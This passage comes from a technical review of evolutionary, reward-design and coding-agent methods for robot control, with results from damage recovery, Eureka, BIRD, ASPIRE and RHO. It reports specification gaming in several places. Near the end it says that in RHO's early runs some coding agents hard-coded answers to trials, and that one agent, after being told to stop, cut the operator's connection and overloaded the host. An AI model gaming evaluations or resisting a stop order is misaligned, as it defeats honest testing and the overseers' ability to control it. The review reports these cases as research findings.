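where V is the reward that one critic predicts, and d is a second critic's prediction of the average descriptors. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. It rises while the behaviour is too far from the request and falls once it is close enough, so that training can concentrate on reward. On six simulated walking tasks, the method produced 15% more diverse behaviours and 38% higher performance than the methods they compared it with.

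Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic has the same goal as quality-diversity search but searches only with gradients. It has no population, mutation or selection, so its results are not evidence that evolutionary variation helps.

### The damaged hexapod

Cully and colleagues' experiment, published in *Nature* in 2015, is the standard demonstration of what a collection can do on a real robot. Their hexapod had 18 motors and a depth camera for estimating how far it had walked. A gait was a repeating pattern, with 36 numbers setting the size and timing of each joint's movement. The six descriptors were the share of time each leg spent on the ground, rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The score was the distance covered in five seconds.

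MAP-Elites ran 40 million trials on a simulation of the intact robot, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer. The resulting map held about 13,000 gaits, each with its simulated speed. The researchers then damaged the real robot and let it search the map without any information about what was broken. The robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured its actual speed, revised the predictions for that gait and similar ones, and chose again. The search stopped when a measured speed reached at least 90% of the highest prediction in the map, or after 20 trials.

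They repeated this with eight separately built maps, five times per map and condition, for 240 experiments in all. The last column gives median speeds.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found by the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
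| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four cases of damage, the median recovery took eight trials and 66 seconds. Most took between 3 and 16 trials, and only 2 of the 240 experiments reached the 20-trial limit. For comparison, the Minitaur needed 50 episodes to adapt its weights to a weak battery and an extra load, although that was a different kind of problem on a different robot.

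Cully and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In simulation, they took off each of the robot's legs in turn and allowed 17 trials. The full method reached 0.26 metres per second. Trying random gaits from the map reached 0.21, while the same kind of search without a map, directly over the 36 parameters, reached only 0.04. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a collection of good gaits, and searching the collection instead of picking at random added about a quarter to the speed. The robot's body also helped, since a six-legged robot can lose a leg and still walk.

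A single fixed gait is a weak baseline. Neither that gait nor the stored ones used sensor feedback to correct individual steps. The experiment doesn't show how a collection would compare with one modern RL controller that adjusts its movements fifty times a second, as ANYmal's does.

### A recovery with three stored gaits

The search over the map is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which models an unknown function from a few expensive measurements and uses the model to choose the next one. Here it models the gap between simulated and real speed. After one trial of gait a, the prediction for any gait x becomes

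μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, a) · (m − P(a))

where P is the simulated speed, m is the measured speed, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as the descriptors of the two gaits move apart. This version ignores measurement noise. With the hexapod's settings, gaits at a distance of 0.2 have a similarity of about 0.8, and those at 0.9 have a similarity of about 0.1.

Suppose the map holds three gaits and the robot's left middle leg breaks. Gaits A and B both rely on that leg and have a similarity of 0.8. Gait C hardly uses it and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others.

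| Gait | Simulated speed (m/s) | After trial 1 | After trial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 (measured) | 0.10 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 (measured) |

The robot tries A first because it has the highest prediction, and measures 0.10, which is 0.30 below the prediction. The prediction for B falls by 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24, and the prediction for C by only 0.03. The best measurement so far is well below 90% of 0.27, so the search continues.

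To choose the next gait, the algorithm adds a bonus to each prediction of 0.05 times the remaining uncertainty, which favours types it knows little about. The total is 0.32 for C and 0.17 for B. The robot tries C and measures 0.25, which is now also the highest prediction, so it stops without testing B.

The method treats damage and the reality gap in the same way, because both appear as a difference between predicted and measured speed. It can therefore tolerate stored gaits that don't work on the real robot, as long as another gait in the collection does.

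### Learning the collection on the robot

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) presents URSA, an extension of Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic. URSA learned without a simulator, from five hours of data on a real Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot. It needs fewer real trials because it learns a model of how the robot responds to actions and practises inside that model.

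URSA used a neural network called an autoencoder to compress the robot's joint angles and body height into two numbers, which served as the descriptors, so nobody had to specify them. It kept a store of 4,096 descriptor values that the robot had reached while upright. Whenever a new value arrived, URSA removed the one closest to its neighbours, which kept the store spread out. Unlike MAP-Elites, it ignored the score when choosing what to remove. An additional critic predicted how far each behaviour would take the robot from an upright posture, and training penalised behaviours that went beyond a limit.

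The researchers then disabled single joints or whole legs and gave the robot eight trials to find a skill that still worked, using the same search as in the hexapod experiment. They compared URSA with DayDreamer, which learns one gait, and DOMiNiC, which learns eight gaits that must each be at least 90% as good as the best. URSA beat its baselines in 5 of 9 simulated cases and 3 of 5 real ones. It also did better than DayDreamer on the undamaged robot.

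The hardware results come from only two training runs, so three wins out of five are weak evidence. In simulation, DOMiNiC's few strong gaits did better than URSA's large collection when a whole leg failed. Grillotti and colleagues attribute some of URSA's losses to its single network, because skills that share weights tend to rely on the same limbs. People still had to bring the robot back when it left the training area.

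### Who chooses the descriptors

For walking, the choice of descriptors seems to matter little. Cully and colleagues replaced leg contact with other measures in simulation, such as body tilt or energy use per leg. After 17 trials, every alternative gave a median speed within 17% of the original. Six descriptors drawn at random from a pool of 63 gave a speed within about 4%, although the researchers had designed the pool.

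A poor choice of how to describe behaviours can leave the one the robot will need out of the collection. In a second experiment, Cully and colleagues used an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin, and described each posture only by where the gripper ended up. The arm recovered in every run for 12 of 14 kinds of damage. For the other two, it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs, because the collection didn't include the postures that would have worked.

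Each cell in the arm's map represented a place to reach, so the same map worked wherever the bin was. The hexapod's 13,000 gaits, however, were all ways of walking forward, so they made the robot more durable at that one task but didn't enable it to do new ones.

The designer still influences which behaviours emerge when the descriptors are learned. Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, trained 100 skills for the A1 in simulation, rewarding skills that a second network could tell apart. When that network received every measurement, most skills made the robot stand still in different poses, and the 100 skills together covered 22% of the range of speeds and tilts. Splitting the measurements among three such networks raised this to 59%, but the researchers chose the split. They also ran the skills on a real A1 but did not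 report success rates. URSA also depends on the designer's choice of measurements, since leaving the rear joints out of the autoencoder's input would probably make the rear legs' movements less varied.

Adding descriptors in case they are useful quickly increases the number of trials needed. The hexapod's 40 million trials averaged about 2,560 per cell. With ten descriptors instead of six, the grid would have 9.8 million cells, and the same number of trials would average about four per cell. Flageat and colleagues divided the descriptor space into a fixed number of regions, between 1,000 and about 1,300. This limits the size of the archive, but each region must cover more kinds of behaviour as descriptors are added.

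### Trying gaits on a damaged robot

Each trial also risks further damage. The hexapod's search ranked gaits by predicted speed and had no separate measure of danger. Some kinds of damage could make the robot flip over, which led to impossible distance readings from the camera. The researchers counted any reading below zero or above two metres as zero. A small hexapod can survive a flip, but a heavier robot might break something else.

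Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, studied how a robot with leg damage can choose a new gait when it is not reset between trials, so a stumble in one trial affects the next. The experiments used only a simulated hexapod. A gait that looks good briefly may fail later, so Kim first ran candidate gaits on damaged robots for twelve segments of 0.75 seconds and then for another three seconds. A model trained on these results chose which gaits to try after new damage. The robot had 24 candidates, all variations of one good gait, and up to ten trials.

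Kim compared the method with a search inspired by Cully and colleagues, using 108 tasks with missing legs, broken legs or locked joints. The method's final gait scored 0.106 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined speed, straightness, energy use and stability. The share of tasks that ended with a nearly useless gait was 27.8 percentage points lower.

Kim's model received a description of the damage, but the comparison search did not. A real robot would need to diagnose the damage to supply that description. The long profiles may also matter less than the paper's title suggests, because choosing gaits by their early performance alone did not give a clearly worse result. Penalising uncertain predictions gave the clearest benefit, and removing the penalty lowered the final score by 0.068.

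Kim also compared the method with a robot that kept its old gait. The new gait's final score was 0.086 higher, but the average score over the whole recovery was about the same. With locked joints, the old gait still worked fairly well, and the trials may have reduced performance more than they improved it during the recovery. A robot that can still walk home may therefore do better to wait until it arrives before searching for a new gait.

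Kim stops the search after repeated failures, but this does not guarantee safety. Safe Bayesian optimisation can exclude gaits that the model predicts are dangerous, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about the robot's behaviour that may no longer hold after a leg breaks.

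## Evolving the reward that the robot learns from

Most of the RL described so far used a hand-written reward. Population-based training could change the weights of the reward's terms, but not the terms themselves. Evolutionary search can also evolve the whole reward function, scoring each candidate by the fitness of the controller that RL trains with it.

### Why rewards are hard to write

The simplest reward for pressing a button is one point when the button goes down. This matches the goal exactly, but a robot that starts with random movements may never touch the button and so have nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore add points for intermediate steps, such as moving the hand closer. The robot learns faster with these extra points, but it may collect them by hovering next to the button without pressing it.

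The reward also has to combine several aims in one number. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid that has to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. If most of the reward depends on the package reaching the target, the robot may learn to throw it.

People usually deal with these problems by trial and error, as Rudin and colleagues did when ANYmal dragged a leg. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of RL researchers and practitioners in which 92% said they designed rewards this way and 89% said the results were suboptimal.

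The search for a better reward R can be written as

R* = argmax over R of E[ F(A(R)) ]

where A(R) is the controller that RL produces under R, and F is its fitness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, traces this formulation to work from 2009. Each evaluation of F takes a full training run, and there is no gradient that leads from the result back to the reward's code. In 2010, researchers were already evolving reward programs, but this took a great many evaluations. Later systems saved trials by tuning only the weights in a fixed template.

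### How Eureka works

Eureka made the search over programs cheaper by having a language model, GPT-4, propose the changes. It works as follows:

1. Give the model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward.
2. Have it write 16 reward functions in Python.
3. Train a controller with PPO under each reward that runs without errors.
4. Score the controllers by fitness, such as the share of successful attempts, and keep the best reward.
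5. Tell the model how each term of that reward, and the fitness, changed during training.
6. Have it write 16 revised versions. It may change a constant, rewrite a term or add a new one.
7. Repeat until there have been five rounds.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of an actual run, which tested eight candidate rewards for teaching a simulated arm to press a button. Each reward was used to train a controller for a million simulation steps. The controller trained under the best reward succeeded in 89% of attempts, and the one trained under the worst never succeeded. The best reward had terms named "reach", "press" and "center". Eureka kept this reward and gave the model a record of how its terms had changed during training. The model then wrote a revised version.

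The 0% and the 89% come from the same round, so they show how much the model's drafts differ, not how much the search improved them. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) also found large differences between candidates. The average candidate failed, and they had to run the search several times to find good ones.

The training record in step 5 helps because a success rate alone doesn't show what went wrong. If the reach term rises while the press term stays at zero, the arm is probably reaching the button without pressing it. When Ma and colleagues gave the model only the fitness, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

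On 24 of 29 simulated tasks, Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the benchmarks' designers. Each search took a lot of computation, with five independent runs of 80 candidate rewards, or 400 per task. Cardenoso and Caarls point out that Eureka still needs a person to supply the fitness measure. That is easy for pressing a button, where the simulator can check for success, but much harder for walking naturally.

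### DrEureka and real robots

Eureka ran its search entirely in simulation, where a controller can often score higher by overworking the motors. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method for real robots by adding a safety instruction to the prompt and having GPT-4 choose the ranges for domain randomisation.

For a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, the instruction asked for a steady body, smooth leg movements and joints kept away from their limits. GPT-4 responded with a reward that multiplied five terms:

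r = exp(−|v − 2|) · exp(−5|h − 0.34|) · exp(−5u) · L · exp(−0.1d)

Here v is the forward speed in metres per second, h the height of the body in metres, u its tilt error and d the change from the previous action. L is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise. A robot running at exactly 2 metres per second with its body 10 centimetres too low loses 39% of the reward, and one with a joint past its limit gets no reward. In a weighted sum like ANYmal's, by contrast, a high score on one term can make up for a penalty on another.

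To set the randomisation ranges, DrEureka changed one physical value at a time, such as friction, and noted the range over which the first controller still worked. GPT-4 then proposed 16 sets of narrower ranges within those limits. The team trained controllers under each set and tested them all with the real robot on a five-metre track, at a target speed of 2 metres per second.

| Reward | Randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
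|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, average of 16 sets | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, best of 16 sets | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, without the tested limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The safety instruction seems to have made the largest difference. Without any randomisation, the robot did not walk under Eureka's reward but reached 1.21 metres per second under DrEureka's. With the same human-designed randomisation, DrEureka's reward did about as well as the human-designed reward, so DrEureka's advantage over the human design came mainly from its randomisation ranges. The average is a fairer comparison than the best of 16, because the researchers picked the best by testing on the same track.

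That selection step can be risky. When GPT-4 chose ranges without being given the tested limits, 15 of the 16 controllers moved in jerky and dangerous ways, and many immediately triggered the motors' power protection. Ma and colleagues list as a limitation that they have no way to choose controllers before real-world tests.

They also applied the method to walking on a yoga ball, a task that had no existing reward. The robot stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, loosely strapped to a person in case it fell. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it once kept going for more than four minutes.

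*DexSim2Real* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has since outperformed DrEureka on a real arm with a four-fingered hand. Over six tasks, including stacking blocks and pouring, it succeeded in 78.2% of attempts, compared with 65.1% for the team's own run of DrEureka. It uses CMA-ES to make the simulator's images look more realistic, but it also relies on touch sensors and a schedule of gradually harder tasks. Removing either of these lowered success to about 70%. The comparison therefore shows that the whole system is better, but not that it has a better reward.

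*HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards more closely. The HARBOR system uses coding agents to set up and run the whole training process. For this test, it designed rewards for the same simulated tasks as Eureka and REvolve, another evolutionary method, with the same language model and time limit. The team then tested HARBOR's controllers on real robots, ten times per task.

| Task | Eureka, simulated | REvolve, simulated | HARBOR, simulated | HARBOR, real |
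|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 0% | 0% | 88.5% | 5 of 10 |
| Put an object in a drawer | 0% | 36.3% | 93.9% | 6 of 10 |
| Lift a box | 99.7% | 93.2% | 100% | 8 of 10 |
| Grasp with a robot hand | 93.5% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 9 of 10 |

All three methods did well on the two easier tasks. On the drawer task, HARBOR and REvolve both identified problems such as the arm hitting the drawer, while Eureka, which was given only numbers, did not. For stacking, human-written advice led HARBOR to reward each stage only after the previous one was complete. The other two methods had to find this approach without that advice, so part of HARBOR's lead came from human knowledge.

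### Which parts of the search help

Researchers who propose a reward search method usually test it on tasks they chose themselves, with their own training code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a framework that implements 14 published methods with shared code. The paper compares six of them on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 controllers in five rounds of eight, except searches with a method called CARD, which trained only four controllers.

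*REvolve* (2024) keeps a population of reward programs, and a language model makes new ones by changing one parent or combining two. In the original version, people compare videos of the trained controllers, and their preferences determine each program's fitness. BIRD used an automatic score instead. REvolve was strongest on three of the four groups of tasks. RDA, the video-based system of Lee and colleagues, was strongest on the remaining group, which has two humanoid tasks. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest.

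It would be natural to conclude that populations help, but BIRD's other experiments don't support this. The researchers took Eureka, RDA and CARD and added 30 design choices in separate tests on nine tasks. Keeping a population of 16 gave no clear benefit, and neither did dividing the population into separately evolving groups. Only four choices clearly helped:

- using the controller from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final one;
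- summarising the feedback for the language model;
- using task success as the fitness;
- showing the model the last four turns of its history.

The researchers then tried 24 variations of RDA and arrived at two new methods, ERA-S and ERA-U. Both keep a single reward and replace it only when a new one beats it. ERA-S ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward or success signal, while ERA-U ranks them by a model's judgement of videos. ERA-S came first overall and ERA-U second, even with the tasks used to develop them excluded. Good results on these tasks therefore don't require a population, although REvolve may still have benefited from one.

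Eureka revises only the best reward from the last round, so it can lose a better one from an earlier round. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards so far and uses separate prompts for new ideas, cautious changes and combinations. On six simulated tasks, it averaged 2.49 on a scale where the human-written reward scores 1, compared with 2.15 for the tree-search method RF-Agent, 1.85 for REvolve and 1.46 for Eureka. However, REvolve did better than RF-Agent in BIRD, so such rankings seem to depend on the choice of tasks.

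Later rounds also helped less in BIRD. The researchers suggest this is because most rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. In a separate test, they limited Eureka to 16 candidates in total and varied how many it produced per round. This made little difference on seven of ten tasks. On the three harder tasks, a single round of 16 did worst, so feedback was useful when the first drafts didn't already solve the problem.

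### High scores for bad movements

A controller can do well in these comparisons and still move in a way that nobody would want, so two of BIRD's researchers rated 257 video clips for whether the robot completed the task and, on most tasks, whether it moved naturally. The clips included 67 of simulated humanoids that had to walk or crawl. Nine of the humanoid controllers earned more than 75% of the reference reward, which is supplied with the benchmark, but the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally, with some flailing their limbs.

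The benchmark was also partly the cause, because it was open to specification gaming even without the search. The researchers wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned a similar reference reward.

In another task, a simulated arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One controller scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that this is enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward already included terms for contact force, but they did not prevent this.

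These findings don't show how common the problem is. The researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores, both raters were co-authors of the study, and everything took place in simulation. Low-scoring humanoids also looked unnatural, with 70 of 73 ratings at the minimum, so the strange gaits were not specific to successful controllers. Across all tasks, 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings had low naturalness ratings.

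### Possible remedies

One remedy is to score video of the robot with a vision-language model, which takes images and text. RDA has such a model divide the instruction into steps and score each one. When the instruction was to push a package, RDA's humanoid pushed it, while Eureka's threw it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents for the physical world, reports average instruction-following scores on humanoid tasks of 0.70 for RDA and 0.47 for Eureka. Another model, GPT-4.1, gave these scores, and it could miss the same failures as the model that guided the search.

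People's judgements suggest a smaller gain. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) combined video feedback with a record of all earlier rewards, so the search can return to a promising one. People preferred ROOT's controllers to those of other methods in 51–63% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

BIRD's results also suggest that video judges become less accurate as controllers improve. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 for high-scoring controllers, nearly twice as much as for weaker ones. The difference for human raters stayed near 0.23. This could limit how much a search that relies on a video judge can improve controllers, since the search needs to distinguish good controllers from very good ones.

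Video also can't show how hard an arm is pressing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* therefore proposes giving judges the measurements that matter for the task, such as speed. This should help with cases like the 3-kilonewton one, because the simulator computes the force, and a designer could reject any controller that exceeds a limit. But no single measurement shows whether a gait looks natural. ERA-S and ERA-U already gave the judge data about the robot's state, and neither consistently produced successful and natural behaviour on the humanoid and patient-care tasks.

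Human preferences could help with gaits. In a test by Ma and colleagues, 20 people compared two running humanoids, and a large majority preferred the one whose reward GPT-4 had revised using a person's comments, even though it ran more slowly. BIRD's raters were also nearly unanimous about the humanoids. Across all tasks, though, they agreed less about naturalness (correlation 0.54) than about completion (0.83). On the patient-care tasks, they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the person, and their completion ratings were higher than the benchmark's. People who compare videos would probably miss excessive force too.

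A person can also inspect and edit evolved reward code, unlike a reward stored in a neural network's weights. A reader might notice that a term for force is missing. Predicting what RL will do with the terms that are there is harder, as the scratching controller shows. Comparing the code with an expert's reward doesn't help much either. The BIRD paper measured how closely evolved rewards matched the reference rewards and found almost no correlation between this similarity and the controllers' scores.

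A reward can also be tested on recorded movements before any training. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tested rewards on recordings of a real robot that people had steered through successful and failed attempts. Rewards that a language model wrote without extra guidance ranked a success above a failure about 54% of the time, close to chance. Rewards written with the help of a model of cause and effect did so about 96.5% of the time.

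An easy test may not rule out any candidate rewards. While developing ERA, the BIRD researchers checked whether each reward gave an expert controller more points than a random one, and all of the roughly 600 candidates passed. Checking whether a reward distinguishes a success from a near miss is a harder test, but it still covers only the recorded movements, and RL may find others that earn more points.

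## Evolving robot programs with coding agents

Eureka and similar methods evolve the reward function and use RL to train the controller. If the controller is a program, evolutionary search can evolve it directly. Recent systems use coding agents (language models that write, run and debug programs) to rewrite the controller.

### Programs as controllers

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, credits a system called Code as Policies with establishing the idea that a language model's Python program can serve as a robot's controller. Researchers now call this approach code-as-policy. A program for picking up a soda can might work like this:

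1. Call a vision network to find the can in the camera image.
2. Use the camera's depth reading to work out where the can is.
3. Call a second network that suggests ways to grip it.
4. Call a motion planner to find a path that avoids the table, and move the arm along it.
5. Close the gripper, lift, and check that the fingers are still holding something. If not, go back to step 1.

The program sets the order of the steps, the numbers it passes to each function, and the response to a failure. People supply the prewritten functions, which handle perception and planning.

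Evolution can also build a controller without such functions. *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (Kelly, Park and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoRobotics-Zero, which starts from basic mathematical operations. Mutation adds, removes or changes single instructions, and crossover swaps a block of code between two programs. The programs had to keep a simulated four-legged robot walking after one leg lost power at a random moment. Fitness combined the walking reward and the time before a fall. Because a damaged robot can avoid falling by standing still, the search gave zero on both measures to programs that kept the robot up for long but earned little reward. The best evolved program kept the robot walking in conditions where two kinds of neural network failed.

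A language model can propose changes to programs in place of random mutation, as in Eureka. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write and revise programs for landing a simulated spacecraft and driving a simulated racing car. The search kept the 16 best programs and gave the model images of how the parent programs had behaved, so that it could identify what had gone wrong. The resulting programs performed about as well as PPO with the same number of simulated episodes. A coding agent can also test its own changes before it submits a program.

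### How ASPIRE finds and repairs faults

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA and four American universities that combines debugging, evolutionary search and a growing library of advice. For each task, a coding agent called the actor writes a program and tests it in simulation. A second agent, the coordinator, assigns tasks and manages the library.

The programs run in an execution engine that records a trace of every function call, with its inputs and outputs, any error, and camera images from just before and after the call. In one household task, the robot found a radio but never got close enough to pick it up. The trace showed that the vision call had worked but the path planner had then failed repeatedly. The program had set a stopping point within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, inside the planner's safety margin. The actor rewrote the program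 to try several directions of approach, and the robot picked up the radio.

An actor that keeps repairing one program can get stuck on a bad strategy. For tasks with low success after debugging, ASPIRE therefore runs an evolutionary search:

1. Run the current program on a set of debug seeds, numbers that each fix a starting layout of the objects. There are 15 of these for each task in LIBERO-Pro, the main benchmark.
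2. Have the actor propose K new programs, based on the three best so far, the traces of their failures and the library.
3. Run all K on the debug seeds and record their success rates and traces.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the best program reaches a target score or the search has used up its rounds.
5. Run the best program once on 50 layouts that played no part in the search.

When a repair works, the actor writes it up as a skill, a short note on how to recognise the failure, when the repair applies and what to do, sometimes with a few lines of code. A separate verifier agent then tries the original task using the skill. The coordinator adds the skill to the library only if the verifier also succeeds.

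Lu and colleagues tested the library on 20 long tasks by having the actor write one program for each, with no debugging. Success averaged 5% with an empty library and 31% with skills from 90 other tasks. But on one task involving a stove and a coffee pot, success fell from 68% to 26% when the library grew from 50 source tasks to 90. The verifier checks a skill only once, on the task it came from, so it can't catch advice that is wrong for a different task.

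### What the evolutionary search adds

LIBERO-Pro takes the LIBERO tabletop tasks and either moves the objects or changes the instruction. Using Claude Opus 4.6 on 60 of these tasks, Lu and colleagues measured average success for three versions of the system:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Base system, which writes a program without debugging | 14% |
| With the execution engine | 62% |
| With the execution engine and evolutionary search | 72% |

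Most of the improvement came from letting the agent see what had failed and fix it. The search then added 10 points. In a rerun, debugging all 60 tasks cost about $1,380, and searching on 31 of them cost another $2,760. That money could instead have paid for several fresh debugging runs, which can also solve a task that failed the first time. In three independent debugging runs on one drawer task, the final programs succeeded on 0%, 100% and 0% of the held-out layouts. Some of the 10 points may therefore come from having more attempts rather than from selection and variation, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

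The system also often kept the wrong program. After each search, it used another 15 layouts to choose between the debugged program and the search's winner. On 13 of the 37 tasks with a search, it chose the program that did worse on the held-out layouts. In one case it kept a program with 8% success over one with 84%. Chance can explain a wrong choice between programs with similar success rates, but is unlikely to explain this one. Choosing correctly every time would have raised average success from 72% to about 78%.

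With stronger language models, debugging alone solved most of the benchmark:

| Language model | 60 shorter tasks, no search | 60 shorter tasks, search | 20 long tasks, no search | 20 long tasks, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 72% | 48% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 98.1% | 87.9% | 89.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

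The shorter tasks belong to three suites, and with the three newer models the search never added more than 2 points to a suite's average. But it helped much more on some hard tasks. With Opus 5, it raised two versions of a task that required putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door from 0% to 42% and 26%.

With Opus 5.5, ASPIRE averaged 99% over all 80 tasks. The system ran searches on nine of them and improved only one, from 90% to 100%, so search added almost nothing to that average. Opus 5.5 also reached 100% on seven tasks from Robosuite, another set of simulated manipulation tasks, and on two household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K. Lu and colleagues don't give separate results with and without search for these nine tasks.

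No method can improve much on a benchmark score of 99%. In a separate case study on harder tasks, the search raised success rates substantially even with the best models. One task was to get an upright book under a shelf too low for the robot's hand. Opus 5.5 wrote a program that knocked the book flat and pushed it under, which worked 68% of the time, and the search raised this to 100%. The search raised the success rate of GPT-6 Astra's program from 22% to 96%. The value of the search depends on whether debugging leaves any tasks unsolved, and stronger models leave fewer unsolved on any given benchmark.

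Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, give better evidence that the way programs vary can matter, because they gave every version of their search the same number of trials. The language model was GPT-5.2. One task was the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four cubes, which takes a simulated arm at least 15 moves. The other was a household task, putting an apple in a microwave, switching it on and putting bread in the fridge. Each generation tested 24 programs in one of three ways:

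| Ways of making new programs | Tower of Hanoi | Household task |
|---|---|---|
| Small edits only | 0% | 0% |
| Small edits and large rewrites | 0% | 0% |
| Small edits, large rewrites and crossover | 97% | 100% |

The small edits built on one another, and the model received a list of earlier edits that had failed. Crossover combined the best program from the small edits with the best from the large rewrites. The success rates of zero exaggerate the difference between the versions without crossover and the full method, because a program that completes most of the puzzle still counts as a failure. With credit for partial progress, the versions without crossover scored between 0.46 and 0.55 on a fitness scale from 0 to 1, and the full method scored 0.98 or more. The results are averages over only three runs.

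The fitness measure also mattered. Sygkounas and colleagues first had the language model write and revise the program that computed fitness. When they used an unrevised draft instead, the full search solved neither task.

### RHO and the Pareto frontier

ASPIRE writes a separate program for each task. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) evolves a repository of code files that handles many tasks. Its search builds on GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), a method for improving prompts. In GEPA-style search, a language model reads a report on what went wrong and writes a revision, and the search keeps candidates that are best at something even if their average is poor.

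Suppose repository A scores 0.9 at lifting, 0.9 at wiping and 0 at passing an object between two arms. B scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0 on the same tasks, and C scores 0, 0 and 0.6. GEPA keeps A and C, because each scores highest on at least one task, and drops B. The kept candidates form the Pareto frontier. Keeping the two repositories with the highest average scores would discard C, the only one that can pass the object.

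For each new candidate, RHO picks a parent from the frontier and gives it to a coding agent, along with a report on the parent's failures. The agent has up to 150 turns, in which it can edit several files, run the code in the simulator and read the errors. If the new repository earns more reward than its parent on a small batch of trials, RHO tests it on a larger validation set and updates the frontier. At the end, RHO selects the repository with the best validation average and freezes it, so no language model edits the code while the robot works.

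On Robosuite, the final repository succeeded in 70.0% of 700 trials. The search had used 70 of those trials for training, but the repository's success rate on them was also 70%, so including them did not inflate the score. The previous record was 68.3%, set by CaP-Agent0, which could call a language model up to 66 times per attempt. When CaP-Agent0 could write its program only once, it scored 24%.

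On LIBERO-Pro, RHO reached 45.0%, compared with 18.2% for CaP-Agent0 and 12.8% for the VLA π0.5. According to Elmaaroufi and colleagues, RHO's lowest success rate was 12.2%, in the suite about picking up different objects, when other objects changed places. ASPIRE's 72% on the same benchmark is not directly comparable because ASPIRE debugged a separate program for every altered task, while RHO trained a single repository on the original tasks and used the altered versions only for the final test.

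Elmaaroufi and colleagues argue that the evolutionary loop is essential, because a single coding agent with the same language model and unlimited turns reached only 30% on Robosuite. However, that agent stopped early, after about $3 of computing, while the full search cost about $2,800. They also argue that a search that followed only the current best might have missed the winning repository, which came from one of a few productive branches. This is plausible, but they infer it from the family tree of one run and did not test such a search.

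In early runs, some agents cheated by writing in the answers to particular trials. One agent was told to stop, and it then cut off the operator's remote connection and overloaded the host computer. RHO therefore now runs the agents in a separate workspace with no access to the scoring code or the test data.

### What has worked on real robots

All of RHO's results come from simulation. Lu and colleagues tested whether ASPIRE's skills could help on a real two-armed robot. The skills came from a simulated Franka, a different kind of arm with different control functions. A coding agent using GPT-5.5 wrote and debugged new programs on the real robot, with or without a relevant skill from the library. The number of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, gives a rough measure of the effort.

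| Task | Success without skill | Success with skill | Tokens without skill | Tokens with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8.7 million | 5.1 million |
| Lift a soda can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 61.9 million | 6.6 million |
| Open and push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 334.9 million | 81.7 million |

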